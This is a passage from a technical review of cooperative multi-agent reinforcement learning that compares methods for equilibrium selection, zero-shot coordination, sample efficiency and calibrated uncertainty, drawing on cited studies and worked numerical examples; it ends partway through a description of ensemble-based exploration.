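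The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at a best joint action. Matignon and colleagues tuned the exploration for each method and gave it up to 5,000 plays per run. They left out lenient learners because these were too hard to tune, so the row for lenient learners comes from Panait and colleagues, whose runs lasted 7,500 plays.

| Learner | Penalty game, $k = -100$ | Climbing game | Climbing, one noisy reward | Climbing, all rewards noisy |
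|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Lenient | not tested | 99.2 | 99.9 | 93.5 |

Lenient learning copes best with noise, but Panait and colleagues tested their lenient algorithm only on one-step games. Matignon and colleagues used a game with several steps, a penalty of −100 and one random reward. Hysteretic learners reached the best outcome in 39% of runs, plain learners in 12% and optimistic learners in none.

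Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give optimism a more principled form. Instead of the average reward, their agents maximise a risk-seeking value, which for a single step is

$$\frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]$$

where a larger $\eta$ gives more weight to the best outcomes. With $\eta = 1$, going left in the penalty game against a random partner is worth about 8.9 even at $k = -100$, and waiting about 1.1. In a small grid task with penalties around the best position, ordinary learners mostly settled on a safer, worse position, while the risk-seeking ones found the best. On a task where two agents keep a ball centred on a table, the gain was small: 169.2 against 167.9 for hysteretic learning, with a spread of about 2 between runs. The version that agents can learn from their own samples also assumes that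 actions have predictable effects.

These methods change which equilibrium the agents are likely to reach, so *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) classes them as methods for selecting equilibria. They do not speed up learning in general. The choice of equilibrium can matter a great deal, because the gap between a bad equilibrium and the best joint policy has no upper limit.

### The reward lost on the way

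The percentages in the table measure only the agents' final performance. They leave out what the agents lost while learning, which matters if each trial uses a real crate.

At $k = -100$, robots that choose at random drop the crate in two lifts out of nine and lose about 20 per lift on average. Going left together yields 8 more per lift than waiting, and a drop yields 102 less than waiting, so it takes about 13 lifts of going left together to make up for one drop. A team with 20 lifts left can still gain overall if it drops the crate once on the way to the better equilibrium, but not if it drops it twice. With thousands left, it can gain even after many drops. A rule that always steers towards the best equilibrium ignores how many lifts remain.

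Claus and Boutilier describe the choice between a run of penalties now and higher rewards later as a decision problem in its own right, but one that can be intractable, so they tried simpler rules for exploring. At $k = -10$ they plotted the average reward over the last ten plays, which includes the penalties received while learning. A purely optimistic rule did badly because it rates left and right equally, and two robots that choose between them independently average 0, less than they would get by waiting. Two other rules led to the best outcome every time. One weighted each action's best value by the probability that the partner would match it. The other averaged the optimistic value with the ordinary expected value, and it lost less reward while learning. These were preliminary tests on one small game. The section on Bayesian exploration describes a learner, later tried on the same game,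 that explicitly weighs the reward lost by exploring.

Optimistic agents, which ignore penalties while learning, can also keep incurring them after training. Matignon and colleagues had two predators learn to catch a prey on a grid, with a reward of 10 for a capture and −50 for a collision or an attack without support. In test runs with no exploration, the optimistic predators made about 25 captures per run and received about six penalties, so they lost slightly more than they earned. The hysteretic predators made about 40 captures and received about three penalties.

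### Equal scores, unequal teamwork

A team can also get a high return while coordinating badly. In the job-allocation test by Cardei and colleagues, when several agents choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. Of 276 comparisons between two methods, 121 had average returns within 1% of each other. Among those 121, one method had at least twice as many clashes as the other in 31 comparisons and at least twice as many lost turns in 38.

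This difference is harmless if a clash only wastes a little time and the return already includes that time. If the clash also uses up battery charge or blocks an aisle, the return leaves out some of the harm. Counting clashes alone would also be misleading. In one warehouse task, MAPPO had far fewer blocked moves than IPPO, but only because its robots did very little. They made 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for IPPO.

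### Private conventions

Agents that train together can settle on habits that work only with each other. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1, except that one lever gives only 0.9. Agents that train together (**self-play**) agree on one of the nine better levers and earn 1. Agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same one, so they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the best choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

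**Zero-shot coordination** means working well with an unfamiliar partner from the start, with no practice together. The usual test is **cross-play**, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains agent 1 for this by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after one of them. In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine equal levers. In each training episode the agents use different random labels, so a habit such as "always lever 4" earns nothing reliable.

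The effect was large in Hanabi, the cooperative card game from the previous section. Agents trained with a leading self-play method scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard the first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play the second". When Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours during training, the cross-play score rose to 15.32 and the self-play score hardly changed. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether their cards are playable raised the cross-play score to 22.07.

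Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two bots. The players averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The test was small, and the players were not experts.

Cross-play between runs of the same program could still overstate how well agents from different teams of engineers would cooperate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) tested this on Yokai, a cooperative card game, with 11 variants of an Other-Play program. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. This is reassuring for Other-Play on Yokai, but they tested no other method or game.

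### Writing everything into the reward

A defender of expected return can reply that these problems are not faults in the objective itself. If dropped crates, clashes and unfamiliar partners matter, the designer should include them in the reward and in the situations the agents train on, and still maximise expected return. Bayesian optimisation also needs a score to maximise, and it can choose badly too if that score leaves out something that matters.

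Penalties are the easiest thing to add to a reward, but they can make learning harder. The penalty game's reward already includes a penalty for dropping a crate, which is why plain learners struggle. Changing $k$ from −5 to −100 leaves the best joint action the same but makes it harder to find.

Waiting, the safe choice, is sometimes the right one. At $k = -100$, robots that both aim to go left average more than the 2 they would get by waiting only if they go opposite ways in fewer than about 7% of lifts. If they will still go opposite ways more often than that after training, they should wait. Maximising expected reward then leads to the right choice, provided that the agents make mistakes about as often in training as they will in use.

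Cardei and colleagues tested the reply directly by subtracting a penalty from the reward during training for every agent that lost a turn in a clash. The clash rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning, while the return on the original task changed by less than 0.4%. Independent Q-learning still had about three times FDQN's clash rate, so the choice of algorithm mattered as well as the reward.

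Expected return does not account for risk, so a certain return of 7 and an even chance of 14 or 0 count as equally good. A designer who prefers the certain 7 can score each episode with a function of its total reward that flattens out at high totals. But the agents can only receive that score at the end of the episode, which makes it harder for them to learn which actions contributed to it. Training on reward alone also does not require a team to report how confident it is, which the section on calibrated uncertainty covers.

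Other-Play applies this reply to unfamiliar partners. It still maximises expected return and changes only the partners that the agents train with. But the designer has to know in advance how those partners might differ, in the form of a list of the game's symmetries. According to *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), removing arbitrary habits also does not by itself determine what agents should coordinate on. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later methods that do not need known symmetries, for example training with deliberately varied partners. That approach takes a lot of compute, and it is unclear how to choose partners that cover everyone the agent might meet, as Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*.

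Chirra and colleagues had more success by asking coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to write policies that would work with independently written partners. The coding agents could test their programs only against themselves and had no access to the games' source code or the internet. The table compares their results with those published for MARL methods on Yokai and on a layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2 that requires partners to form a convention during play.

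| Method | Yokai: self-play | Yokai: cross-play | Overcooked V2: self-play | Overcooked V2: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 7.5 | 1.6 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (coding agent) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (coding agent) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 174 | 172 |

The coding agents' only numerical feedback was the self-play score, the same signal that leads ordinary training to private conventions. The difference in outcome probably comes from the instruction to work with strangers and from what the models already knew about how others might approach the task. Knowledge of these kitchens seems unlikely to explain it, since GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the benchmark's six layouts. Capability also matters. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and found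 that their programs still relied on arbitrary conventions that broke down in cross-play.

In Hanabi, the coding agents' programs scored lower than the best MARL agents, both in self-play and in cross-play between runs. But when Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a written description of conventions that human players use, their programs, paired with a bot that follows the same conventions, did better than those MARL agents. The best results with that bot, and with bots trained on records of human games, came from MARL agents trained for reward in self-play with an added incentive to choose the moves that a coding agent's program would make.

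## Why learning to coordinate takes so many trials

The ARCO-BO paper's second criticism is that MARL methods need too many trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, model-free methods for cooperative teams often use millions or billions of samples, even in environments with simple, discrete actions. This has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Rare joint actions

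With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, there are $k^n$ joint actions. Some tasks give a reward only if every agent takes one particular action at the same step. Agents that choose uniformly at random succeed with probability $k^{-n}$, so they need $k^n$ trials on average to get their first reward. They need many more if they have already settled on other actions and only occasionally try the required one.

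| Agents | Average wait if each picks among three actions at random | Average wait if each tries the required action 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 trials | 400 trials |
| 5 | 243 trials | 3.2 million trials |
| 10 | 59,049 trials | about 10 trillion trials |

If a task needs the right joint action several steps in a row, the expected number of attempts multiplies with each step. Two robots that each choose at random among three actions get three such steps right once in 729 attempts on average.

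Rewards for partial progress shorten the wait for feedback, which is one reason to reward robots for reaching and grasping as well as for lifting. Without these rewards, agents also waste effort. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) points out that agents unaware of each other's efforts explore redundantly. Its method gives each agent an extra reward for observations that add to what the whole team has explored, and teams trained this way learned faster on tasks with sparse rewards. Adding random actions, a standard single-agent technique, is not a safe substitute. Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause (2022) note in *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* that it can provably fail in teams.

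In general, the number of trials a team needs unavoidably depends on the number of joint actions, however clever the team is. *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (Xu, Nguyen and Chang, 2026) shows this for one-step problems in which each agent controls one part of a joint choice and the agents must find the best few combinations. The dependence arises because the value of a combination need not follow from its parts. For example, two drugs that are each safe alone can be toxic together.

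Poor communication adds surprisingly little to the number of trials. If all agents receive the same reward, they can agree beforehand on an order for trying the combinations and then keep identical records, so they need no extra trials even when they cannot see each other's actions. If each agent gets its own noisy reward and cannot see the others' actions, the number of trials rises about fourfold. Structure in the task helps far more. When the reward is a sum of the agents' separate contributions, the number of trials falls from exponential to polynomial.

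### Too many joint policies

A team that sees only part of the state also needs a rule for every history of observations. In an episode of $H$ steps, an agent with $|O|$ possible observations can meet $(|O|^H-1)/(|O|-1)$ different histories, and its policy must name one of its $|A|$ actions for each. For $N$ agents, Zhang and colleagues give the number of joint policies as

$$\left(|A|^{\frac{|O|^H-1}{|O|-1}}\right)^N$$

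Take two robots that can lift, hold or lower, and whose only sensor reports "slip" or "no slip".

| Steps in the episode | Histories per robot | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 5 | 31 | about $4 \times 10^{29}$ |

The count is doubly exponential in the length of the episode, since the exponent itself grows exponentially.

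A problem can have a huge number of policies and still be solved efficiently. When a single agent sees the full state, for example, an algorithm can work backwards from the last step and find the best action in each state. That problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in time polynomial in its size. Solving a Dec-POMDP, even approximately, is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the general case. It is harder because what one agent can infer from its observations depends on the other's policy. Robot 1 cannot tell what a slip means without knowing how robot 2 would have behaved, so the two policies have to be worked out together.

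This hardness result is about computation and would hold even if the team had a perfect description of its environment, so it doesn't determine how many trials the team needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, with finitely many states and no randomness in the observations, a method that learns a model of the environment needs a number of trials that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and joint actions. The team can then do the hard search inside the model, whereas a model-free team has to search with real trials. Either way, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

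### Noise from teammates

Methods such as MAPPO estimate from a batch of trials how each agent should change its policy. An agent's estimate is noisy because the return also depends on what its teammates happened to do. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), which builds on the analysis in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), approximates the variance of agent $i$'s estimate $\hat g^i$ as

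$$\text{Var}(\hat g^i) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

If the two kinds of noise are equally large, a team of 100 has 50 times the variance of a team of two, so it needs a batch 50 times as large for the same precision. The 2026 paper found this linear growth in a controlled congestion game.

Low-variance estimates may still contain almost no information. Suppose ten agents each choose at random between lifting and not lifting, and earn a reward only if all of them lift. On average, the reward is zero in 1,023 of every 1,024 trials, and so is any estimate that multiplies the reward by a direction of change. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) proves for a simple game with two actions per agent that the chance of a step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, even though the variance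 in that game also falls.

### What theory guarantees

The clearest theoretical results on trial counts are for tabular Markov games, where there are finitely many states and actions and every agent sees the full state. Let $S$ be the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $A_i$ the number of actions of agent $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the most that any agent could gain by deviating. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors.

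*A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) gave an early bound for games with many players. Its method estimates the effect of every joint action, and the number of episodes it needs is on the order of

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

A year later, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, replaced the product of the action counts with the largest one:

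$$\frac{H^5 S \max_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion possible joint actions, although each agent chooses from only ten. V-learning avoids this growth by storing one value per state instead of one per state and joint action. In each state, each agent chooses actions using a rule that is guaranteed to do well even if the rewards shift arbitrarily, so the agent can cope with teammates whose behavior keeps changing. The agents learn separately and do not need to see each other's actions.

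The smaller bound comes with a weaker guarantee. The equilibrium described in the first section, where agents choose independently, is a **Nash equilibrium**. In a **coarse correlated equilibrium**, a shared random signal, such as a coin that both robots can see, may tell each agent what to do, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. A **correlated equilibrium** also requires that no agent gain by deviating after seeing its own instruction. Every Nash equilibrium meets both definitions, but an equilibrium can meet them without being a Nash equilibrium.

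V-learning finds Nash equilibria only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites a proof that, with more players and unrelated rewards, any algorithm may need exponentially many trials in the number of players to find even an approximate Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the game lasts one step, each player has two actions and the rewards contain no noise. The paper also shows that when players share a reward, they can reach a Nash equilibrium in a number of trials that grows with the sum of their action counts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, Q-FTRL, for which the number of trials also depends on that sum, but it assumes a simulator that the learner can start from any state with any joint action.

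| Result | How action counts enter | Ten agents, ten actions each | What the learner finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* | Product | 10 billion | Any of the three equilibria |
| V-learning (Jin and colleagues) | Largest | 10 | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
| V-learning (Jin and colleagues) | Largest, squared | 100 | Correlated equilibrium |
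| Q-FTRL (Chen and colleagues) | Sum | 100 | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Shared reward (Song and colleagues) | Sum | 100 | Nash equilibrium |

In general, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the largest number of actions available to any one agent. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) explains why with a simple case. If one of two agents has only one action, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem and needs as many trials as that problem requires. It is not yet known whether a method can match this growth rate and also have the best possible dependence on episode length, though Chen and colleagues conjecture that one can.

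Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the product of the agents' action counts from the sample bound for agents that prepare for the worst environment within some distance of the expected one. But the new bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples instead of four.

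### Why an equilibrium is not enough

None of the bounds that need fewer samples guarantees the best joint behaviour. In the penalty game from the previous section, waiting together is a Nash equilibrium, so it satisfies all three definitions. The method of Song and colleagues lets one agent at a time learn its best reply while the others stay fixed, and it stops when no agent can improve by a set margin. If it starts with both robots waiting, it stops at once, with a reward of 2 instead of 10.

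The gap between finding an equilibrium and finding the best joint action can be much wider. Suppose ten agents have ten actions each, and exactly one joint action gives a reward of 1 while all the others give 0. Any joint action that differs from the best one in at least two places is an equilibrium, because no agent can get the reward by changing only its own action. The game has 9,999,999,909 of these zero-reward equilibria. A learner can find one almost immediately, but finding the best joint action takes about five billion trials on average, even without noise.

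Most real tasks are easier than this because nearly correct joint actions usually earn some reward. But the theory does not predict how much these partial rewards will help on a given task. The results also leave out partial observation, which most of the team tasks described so far involve.

### Measured trial counts

Published training runs range from millions to billions of steps. In *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026), four-agent teams trained for two million steps, and some eight-agent teams for four million. Simulated robot teams trained for two to three million. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), a survival game in which agents gather, build and fight, allows each algorithm a billion steps. Runs on the related benchmark in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) lasted three billion steps. At the end, the agents were still improving and their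 total reward was well below the maximum.

The time this takes depends on the simulator. The table compares four training runs with the wing study from the first section.

| Training run | Trials | Computing time | Trials per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Craftax*, four agents | 250 million steps | 57 minutes | 263 million steps |
| *Multi-Agent Craftax*, three cooperating agents | 250 million steps | 52 minutes | 288 million steps |
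| *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* | 1 billion steps | under two days | over 20 million steps |
| *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy | 5 million episodes | 77.5 GPU-hours | about 65,000 episodes |
| Air jets on a wing (Montalà and colleagues) | 990 episodes | about 48,000 GPU-hours | 0.02 episodes |

The wing agents used by far the most computing, although they had far fewer trials than any of the others. Physical robots would face a similar problem. If one control step lasts a twentieth of a second, two million steps take 28 hours and a billion take 19 months, not counting repairs or resets.

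Fewer trials do not always mean faster training, either. Model-based methods need fewer trials, but searching with the learned model takes time. *MATCHA* (2026) moves this kind of method onto a graphics processor, and its experiments measure win rate against both elapsed time and number of samples.

### Getting more from each trial

Agents with similar roles can share one network, which then learns from every agent's experience at each step. Ten agents therefore collect up to ten times as much experience. The gain is usually smaller because experiences from the same step are similar, and even a tenfold saving is small compared with 59,049 joint actions. Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler kind of sharing, in which $K$ learners work in separate copies of the same single-agent environment and periodically average their estimates. If they average often enough, each learner needs about $1/K$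 as many samples as it would using the same scheme alone, so learning finishes sooner but the total number of samples does not fall.

A **coordination graph** can save far more because it specifies which agents affect each other. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) breaks the team's value into values for pairs of agents. Ten agents with three actions each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine joint actions, so there are 405 values instead of one for each of the team's 59,049 joint actions. All pairs share the same networks, which train on every pair's experience. To choose actions, the agents pass messages about which choices suit each pair until they settle on a joint action.

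The method also keeps separate values for the task and for a safety constraint, such as avoiding collisions. A user can change the balance between the two after training, while the standard methods it was compared with needed a new training run for each balance. In a navigation task with up to ten agents, the single trained model offered better trade-offs than QMIX, MAPPO and the other baselines.

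But the guarantees assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so that agents interact only through the reward. This is reasonable for robots moving to separate targets, but not for two robots holding one crate, because the crate's movement depends on both. Someone also has to know which agents interact. *Controlling Large Scale Multi-Agent Environments with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Bargiacchi, 2024) treats the graph of these interactions as prior knowledge. Combining the graph with learned models allowed one of the thesis's algorithms to scale to hundreds of agents.

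Learners can also reuse old trials. PPO, on which MAPPO is based, uses each batch for a few updates and then discards it. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) studies single-agent variants that keep recent batches and reweight them. Q-learning methods already store old trials, and they can make more updates per new trial. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) cites evidence that this significantly improves sample efficiency in MARL. Too many updates per trial can damage a network's ability to keep learning, a problem known as plasticity loss.

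Reusing old trials is riskier in teams because they show how teammates used to behave. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial remedy, which is to store a "fingerprint" with each trial, such as the training iteration or the exploration rate at the time. The network can then learn to tell teammates' old behaviour from their new behaviour.

Another remedy is to weight each old trial by how likely the current policies are to repeat its actions, relative to the policies that produced it. For a whole team, this weight is the product of one ratio per agent, so it can become very large. If 196 agents have each become just 10% more likely to repeat their actions, the weight is about 130 million. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) tested this on a traffic network with 196 intersections. Learning collapsed with the joint ratio even at standard settings, but proceeded normally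 when each agent used only its own ratio.

A team can also choose its new trials more carefully. Corrado and Hanna's adaptive sampling method steers agents towards neglected combinations of actions. When the policies stayed fixed, it matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with 30–50% fewer samples. Correcting each agent's choices separately generally did not reduce the error in the combinations, so it matters that the corrections are coordinated. But the method needs a central policy over joint actions, which they expect to be difficult with many agents. Other methods, covered in the next section, send agents where an ensemble of networks disagrees.

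### When several learners need fewer samples than one

Dividing a task among several agents can also reduce the number of trials needed to learn it, as *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) shows in a mathematical analysis of language models. The paper compares one model that writes a whole response with several specialised models that each write one segment in turn, such as a plan, a solution and a check.

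If the reward for each segment depends on that segment alone, the hardest segment largely determines how many samples the specialists need, because each sampled response trains all of them at once. If the reward for a segment also depends on the earlier ones, the sample requirements add up and the advantage over a single model shrinks. As a rough illustration, three segments that need 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 samples on their own would need about 5,000 together in the first case and about 8,000 in the second.

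Designers can divide a task into segments and reward each one separately, even when the segments depend on each other. The specialists then learn from a reward that differs from the one the designer cares about. For instance, a good solution to a bad plan would receive the full reward. Su and Wu calculate when the saving in samples is still worth this error.

The agents in this analysis take turns, and each sees what the earlier ones wrote. The analysis does not directly apply to two robots lifting a crate, because they have to act at the same moment without knowing each other's choices. It is consistent with the results on additive rewards and coordination graphs, which also show that a team needs fewer trials to learn when its members' contributions are separate.

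### When trials are nearly free

The main reply to the criticism is that trial counts hardly matter any more. Running both the simulator and the learner on a graphics processor avoids slow data transfers and allows thousands of games to be played in parallel. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) trained a version of MAPPO with memory on a team combat game at 29,878 game steps per second, using a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, a billion steps take about nine hours. All the training in the paper took 101.6 GPU-hours.

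The reply is convincing for games and other settings whose rules take little computation, and for some robots, such as the humanoids from the first section. In these cases, an engineer has little reason to prefer a method that uses a thousandth as many trials but is harder to set up.

Faster simulation does not remove the exponential growth. With ten actions per agent, a simulator that is ten times faster allows random search with only one more agent in the same time. At 75,000 steps per second, about the rate of the *Multi-Agent Craftax* runs, ten random agents would need 37 hours on average to find the single rewarded combination of actions. Eleven agents would need 15 days, and 13 would need about four years.

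Learning in simulation also requires a fast and accurate simulator, which some problems lack. Bargiacchi names traffic control, warehouses and wind farms as areas where the large amounts of data that teams need may be hard and expensive to gather. Xu and colleagues mention drug combinations, where each trial is a laboratory experiment. The wing has a simulator, but running five million episodes one after another would take about 7,600 years.

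Design problems like those in the ARCO-BO paper belong to this second group almost by definition, since engineers with a fast, accurate simulator would have little need for sample-efficient methods.

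## Calibrated uncertainty and whether reward-trained teams have it

The ARCO-BO paper's third criticism of MARL methods is that they lack calibrated uncertainty. Before an expensive lift, an engineer may want to know how likely the robots are to succeed and what range the score will probably fall in. A team can earn a high return without producing either estimate, and any estimate it does produce may be badly wrong.

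### Checking stated confidence

Confidence is calibrated, as the first section explained, if it matches what happens. For an agent's stated chance of success $c$, this means

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

An interval is calibrated if it contains the true outcome as often as claimed. For a 90% interval that runs from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$,

$$\Pr\big(l(x) \le y \le u(x)\big) = 0.9$$

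If a team gives 90% intervals for the scores of 200 lifts, about 180 scores should fall inside. If only 120 do, the intervals are too narrow. If all 200 do, they are too wide, and the engineer may run unnecessary tests. Both definitions describe averages, which can hide failures. If one crate in five is heavy, intervals that contain the score for every light crate but only half of the heavy ones still reach 90% coverage overall.

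The **Brier score** measures stated probabilities against what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. An agent that always says 50% scores exactly 0.25, whatever happens. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the agent says $c$, its expected score is

$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first part is zero only if $c = p$, so the agent does best by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second part depends on how predictable the outcome is, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without the success rate. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.24 if it always reports 60%, and 0.40 if it always reports 100%.

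If 60% of lifts succeed, always saying 60% is calibrated, but it does not help the engineer decide which lifts to cancel. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and AUROC in three coding agents from early 2026. When the agents reviewed finished work on 100 programming tasks, their average estimates of the chance of success ranged from 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the work succeeded. Statistically rescaling one agent's estimates removed almost all of its calibration error but left its AUROC at 0.58, because rescaling does not change which estimates are higher than others.

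When many trials are practical, a designer can measure reliability directly instead of relying on the agents' own estimates. If 900 of 1,000 simulated lifts succeed, the true success rate is probably between about 88% and 92%. Real robots usually allow far fewer trials, so the range is much wider. Shibata and colleagues' two robots succeeded in nine of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 99.7%, even if every attempt was equally hard.

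### What an agent can be uncertain about

Suppose the robots have never lifted anything above 20 kg, and someone hands them a 30 kg crate. Their uncertainty about the result is **epistemic** because it comes from a lack of data, and a few heavy lifts would reduce it. If the load inside the crate slides about at random, the uncertainty is **aleatoric**, and no number of lifts will remove it. An engineer would run more trials to reduce the first and pack the crate better to reduce the second.

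Methods such as MAPPO learn a probability for each action. This probability describes how often the robot chooses the action, not how confident it is that the action will succeed. A robot that picks "quick" with probability 0.99 may still drop half the crates it lifts that way. Early in training, these methods deliberately spread the probability across actions so that the robot explores.

However, one robot's randomness becomes part of the other's environment. *Ensemble-MIX* (Danino and Shimkin, 2025) counts both teammates' random actions and the changes in their policies as they learn as aleatoric uncertainty. An agent's unfamiliarity with its teammates' policies is epistemic. The two kinds are hard to separate in a team because data about a partner go out of date as the partner learns.

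### A learned value has no error bar

Q-learning keeps only one number for each action. If that number is 5 for "quick", the robot may have earned exactly 5 in each of a thousand lifts, earned 10 and 0 equally often, or tried only once. An engineer would respond differently to each case, but the value is the same. A neural network also produces values for situations that never came up in training, with no sign that they are guesses.

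This causes practical trouble when robots meet for the first time. *Leave It Better Than Found* (Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of robots that work one after the other, such as a cleaner that moves a table and a second robot that must then cross the room. The second robot shares its learned value function, and the first uses it to choose where to leave things. But the function badly overestimated the value of a handoff spot that the second robot had not seen in training.

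The proposed remedy is to measure how far a handoff state lies from the second robot's training data, as the average distance to its five nearest neighbours. The planner ignores the state's estimated value if this distance is larger than nearly all the corresponding distances among the training states, and trusts it fully if the distance is typical of them. The filter needs no retraining. Its trust score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability that the estimated value is right.

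A **Gaussian process** does give an error bar. It is a statistical model that returns a mean and a standard deviation for an unknown function at every input. It starts from an assumption, called a kernel, about how similar the function's values are at two inputs. A common kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\lambda^2}\right)$$

where the length scale $\lambda$ is roughly the distance over which values stay similar. Suppose $x$ is how far apart the robots grip the crate, and one lift at $x_1$ gives a score $y_1$, measured in standard deviations from the average. Ignoring noise, the prediction for another width is

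$$\text{mean} = k(x, x_1)\,y_1, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1 - k(x, x_1)^2}$$

With $\lambda = 20$ cm and a first lift at 40 cm, the standard deviation is 0.47 at 50 cm. At 80 cm it is 0.99, almost the same as its value of 1 before any lift. The formulas for many lifts use matrices but work in the same way.

Once the kernel is fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the trials were, not on the score $y_1$, so the error bar is only as reliable as the kernel. If the true length scale is 5 cm but the engineer has assumed 20 cm, the model's 95% interval at 50 cm contains the true score only about 54% of the time. In practice, engineers estimate the length scale from the trials, but a handful of trials may provide little information about it.

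Neural value estimates can rest on similar assumptions, with similar consequences. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses random networks that approximate a Gaussian process, and its experiments show that the assumed prior determines what kind of uncertainty the networks produce. It describes existing methods of this type as still brittle across environments. In an older alternative, a neural network compresses each situation and a Gaussian model predicts the value from the result. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this model's uncertainty grows far from the training data, as it should, but that the model does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

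### Ensembles as a substitute

MARL researchers more often use an ensemble of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights and different samples of the data. The networks should agree where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs can serve as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

EMAX, the method that Schäfer and colleagues propose, gives each agent an ensemble of value functions and uses it in three places. During training, each agent explores by choosing the action with the highest

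$$Q_i^{\text{mean}}(h_i, a_i) + \beta\, Q_i^{\text{std}}(h_i, a_i)$$

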